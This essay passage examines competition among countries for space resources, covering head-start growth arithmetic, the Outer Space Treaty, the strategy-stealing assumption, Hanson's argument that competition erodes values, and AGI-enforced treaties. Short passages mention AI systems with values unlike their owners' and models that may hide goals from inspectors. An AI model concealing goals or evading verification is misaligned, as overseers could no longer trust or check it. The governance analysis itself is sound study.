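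A head start matters more the faster industry in space can grow. In the Mercury calculation, the area of the collectors grows from one square kilometre to about 42 quadrillion in 31 years, doubling every seven months on average. Suppose two countries grow at that rate until they run out of material. A country with 60% of the starting capacity would end up with about 90% of the total if it began 18 months before its rival. If capacity doubled only every five years, the same head start would leave it with about 65%.

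A smaller country could use a head start too. At the faster rate, the country with 40% of the starting capacity would finish with about 80% if it began 18 months early. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly argues that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by starting on a Dyson swarm first.

The United States is currently in the best position to expand into space first. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is in service. They consider several advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more practice with robots in space, and the ability to build with material already there. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground,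 or attacking launch sites.

A rival might also threaten nuclear war. In a LessWrong discussion, Jordan Stone doubts anyone would believe that a superpower would bring about its own destruction over being refused half the galaxy. The threat would be easier to believe in a dispute over the solar system, where the leader could soon turn its new energy and factories into weapons.

### The Outer Space Treaty and the power to set rules

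The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined, forbids states from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

The treaty limits ownership and control much less than it limits territorial claims. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) observes that it requires states to oversee their companies in space and lets owners keep the property they send there. A country's laws can therefore apply to its companies' machines in places the country is not allowed to claim.

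The treaty is also unclear about which private uses of space resources it permits. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and MacAskill describes the current American position as very permissive. On that view, a company could take Mercury apart and own all the pieces without anyone having claimed the planet. A state could also leave the treaty with one year's notice.

Countries are already competing on a much smaller scale. The Belfer Center describes a contest between the United States and China for the Moon's south pole, which probably has a lot of water ice. The center notes that the country that arrives first can gain influence over who uses the area later.

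A country with enough influence over the rules for dividing space might not need to win such contests. If governments divided space equally among everyone alive today, Americans would get about 4% and Chinese people about 17%. If they divided it in proportion to current economic output, the United States would get about a quarter. If space went to whoever arrived first, a country with 99% of launch capacity might get nearly all of it.

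Rules could also govern what owners do with their shares. MacAskill asks whether people should be allowed to create beings that suffer terribly, how much of space should become a nature reserve, and which resources people should govern collectively. If one country's answers became binding on everyone, it would spread some of its values to places it never owned. Other governments would want a say, so the rules would probably be a compromise unless one country was already dominant.

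It may be easier to agree on such rules early. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that governments could most easily agree on matters that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. MacAskill proposes that new space laws include a clause making such settlement conditional on international agreement, and he expects little opposition. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, however, concludes from past experience that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. Even if governments did sign one because it required no sacrifice at the time, they would be tempted to break it once they could reach other stars.

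### Whether a share of resources keeps its influence

A country with a fifth of all resources will keep a fifth of the influence over the future only if larger rivals can't use their resources more effectively. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) named the idea that they can't. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then steal that strategy.

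Christiano was writing about competition between people and AI systems that don't share their values. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they want. The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose one country has a fifth of all resources, and everyone else is divided into four groups with a fifth each. If all five can copy one another's strategies, none should expect to end up with more than a fifth.

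Christiano has said he meant this assumption as a premise for other arguments, and it could fail for a country in several ways. A rival with four times the resources might conquer the country, which is why the assumption works much better if defence is dominant. Larger organisations may also be more efficient. Wei Dai points out in his comments on the post that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand, and a country with inferior AI would have the same problem.

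A country might also care more about the present than its rivals do. Suppose two countries each have half the world's resources, and one of them spends half of its share on the people alive today. Its share of the resources left for the long term falls to a third. Christiano considers this a one-time loss that doesn't change the basic argument. Dai isn't sure it would happen only once, and adds that even one such loss could waste much of the future's potential value. Christiano is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an AI that seems like a good idea at the time but doesn't share their values.

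Sometimes a country's values prevent it from copying the winning strategy. If a rival grows by creating billions of digital workers and a country's religion forbids it to create any, that country must either change its values or fall behind.

### Whether competition erodes fixed values

Robin Hanson argues that decentralised competition favours the fittest values, which turns this last problem into a general objection. A country that spent part of its income on religion, leisure or justice would grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything. Suppose the two start with equal wealth, and the first grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%. After a century the first has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries it has less than 1%.

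This is a serious problem for a country that hopes to keep a share by peaceful competition alone, but only while growth continues. Once every resource has an owner who can defend it, a slow-growing country stops losing share because its rivals have no unclaimed resources left to expand into. How much it loses before then depends on how long the competition lasts.

Rapid settlement would make that period short. Armstrong and Sandberg expect probes to fly directly to distant targets, so two or three generations of self-copying machines could reach nearly every star within range. Natural selection usually needs many more generations than that to change a population much. A country could also imitate its most aggressive competitors during settlement and spend its resources on its own values only afterwards. Its values would then have to survive a long period in which nobody acted on them, and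 an AGI might preserve them more reliably than a human society would.

Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for the years before settlement, when countries compete on Earth and in the solar system, and for any future in which defence never becomes dominant.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries could avoid much of this competition if they could make promises they couldn't break. MacAskill suggests that two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty, as a single state might have it enforce a constitution. Both would build their military and police AIs to obey the treaty. If a leader later ordered an attack, these AIs would refuse, and they would also stop him from building new ones that would comply.

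Each country would need proof that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its trained parameters. Inspectors would also have to check that each machine was running the parameters they had read, and sampling could help with this. If 1% of a country's robots were disloyal, a random check of 500 would find at least one more than 99% of the time. But sampling can't detect undeclared robots, so inspectors would need access to chip factories, power stations and anywhere else that could support a hidden army.

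Governments are a long way from being able to do any of this. Companies can't yet confidently rule out hidden goals in models they trained themselves, and a foreign government would have to examine models built by people with a reason to deceive it. Inspection could also reveal military secrets, so both sides might refuse it.

Verification would become even harder after settlement. *MAD with Aliens?* points out that people can do little to check whether a statement is true over interstellar distances without visiting. So the two countries would probably have to inspect each other's probes before launch and design both fleets to follow the treaty.

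If such a treaty worked, it could preserve several nations' values at once. For example, the United States might govern 60% of the solar system under its own constitution while the Chinese Communist Party governed the rest, with neither able to invade the other. A treaty that guaranteed only borders would leave both free to change their values. If each also used AGI to keep its own values from changing, the result would be global value lock-in with two surviving sets of values.

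MacAskill argues that a leading country should prefer a treaty dividing the future to a fight over it, because a certain 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, so his argument requires either that the last fifth is worth less to the country than the first, or that fighting would destroy part of the pie. Both are true of a country that mainly wants its own people to live well and safely. But some countries believe that everybody should be free, or should follow the true religion. They may value each additional world as much as the last, and could find it very hard to accept a treaty that permanently leaves a fifth of all people under a system they consider evil. The two sides might still agree to ban a few things everywhere, such as torture.

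MacAskill would also prefer the first agreements to expire. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because the Earth belongs to the living. In the 1960s, the countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary treaty on space would leave later generations more choice, but it would also give each side a reason to get stronger before the next negotiation.
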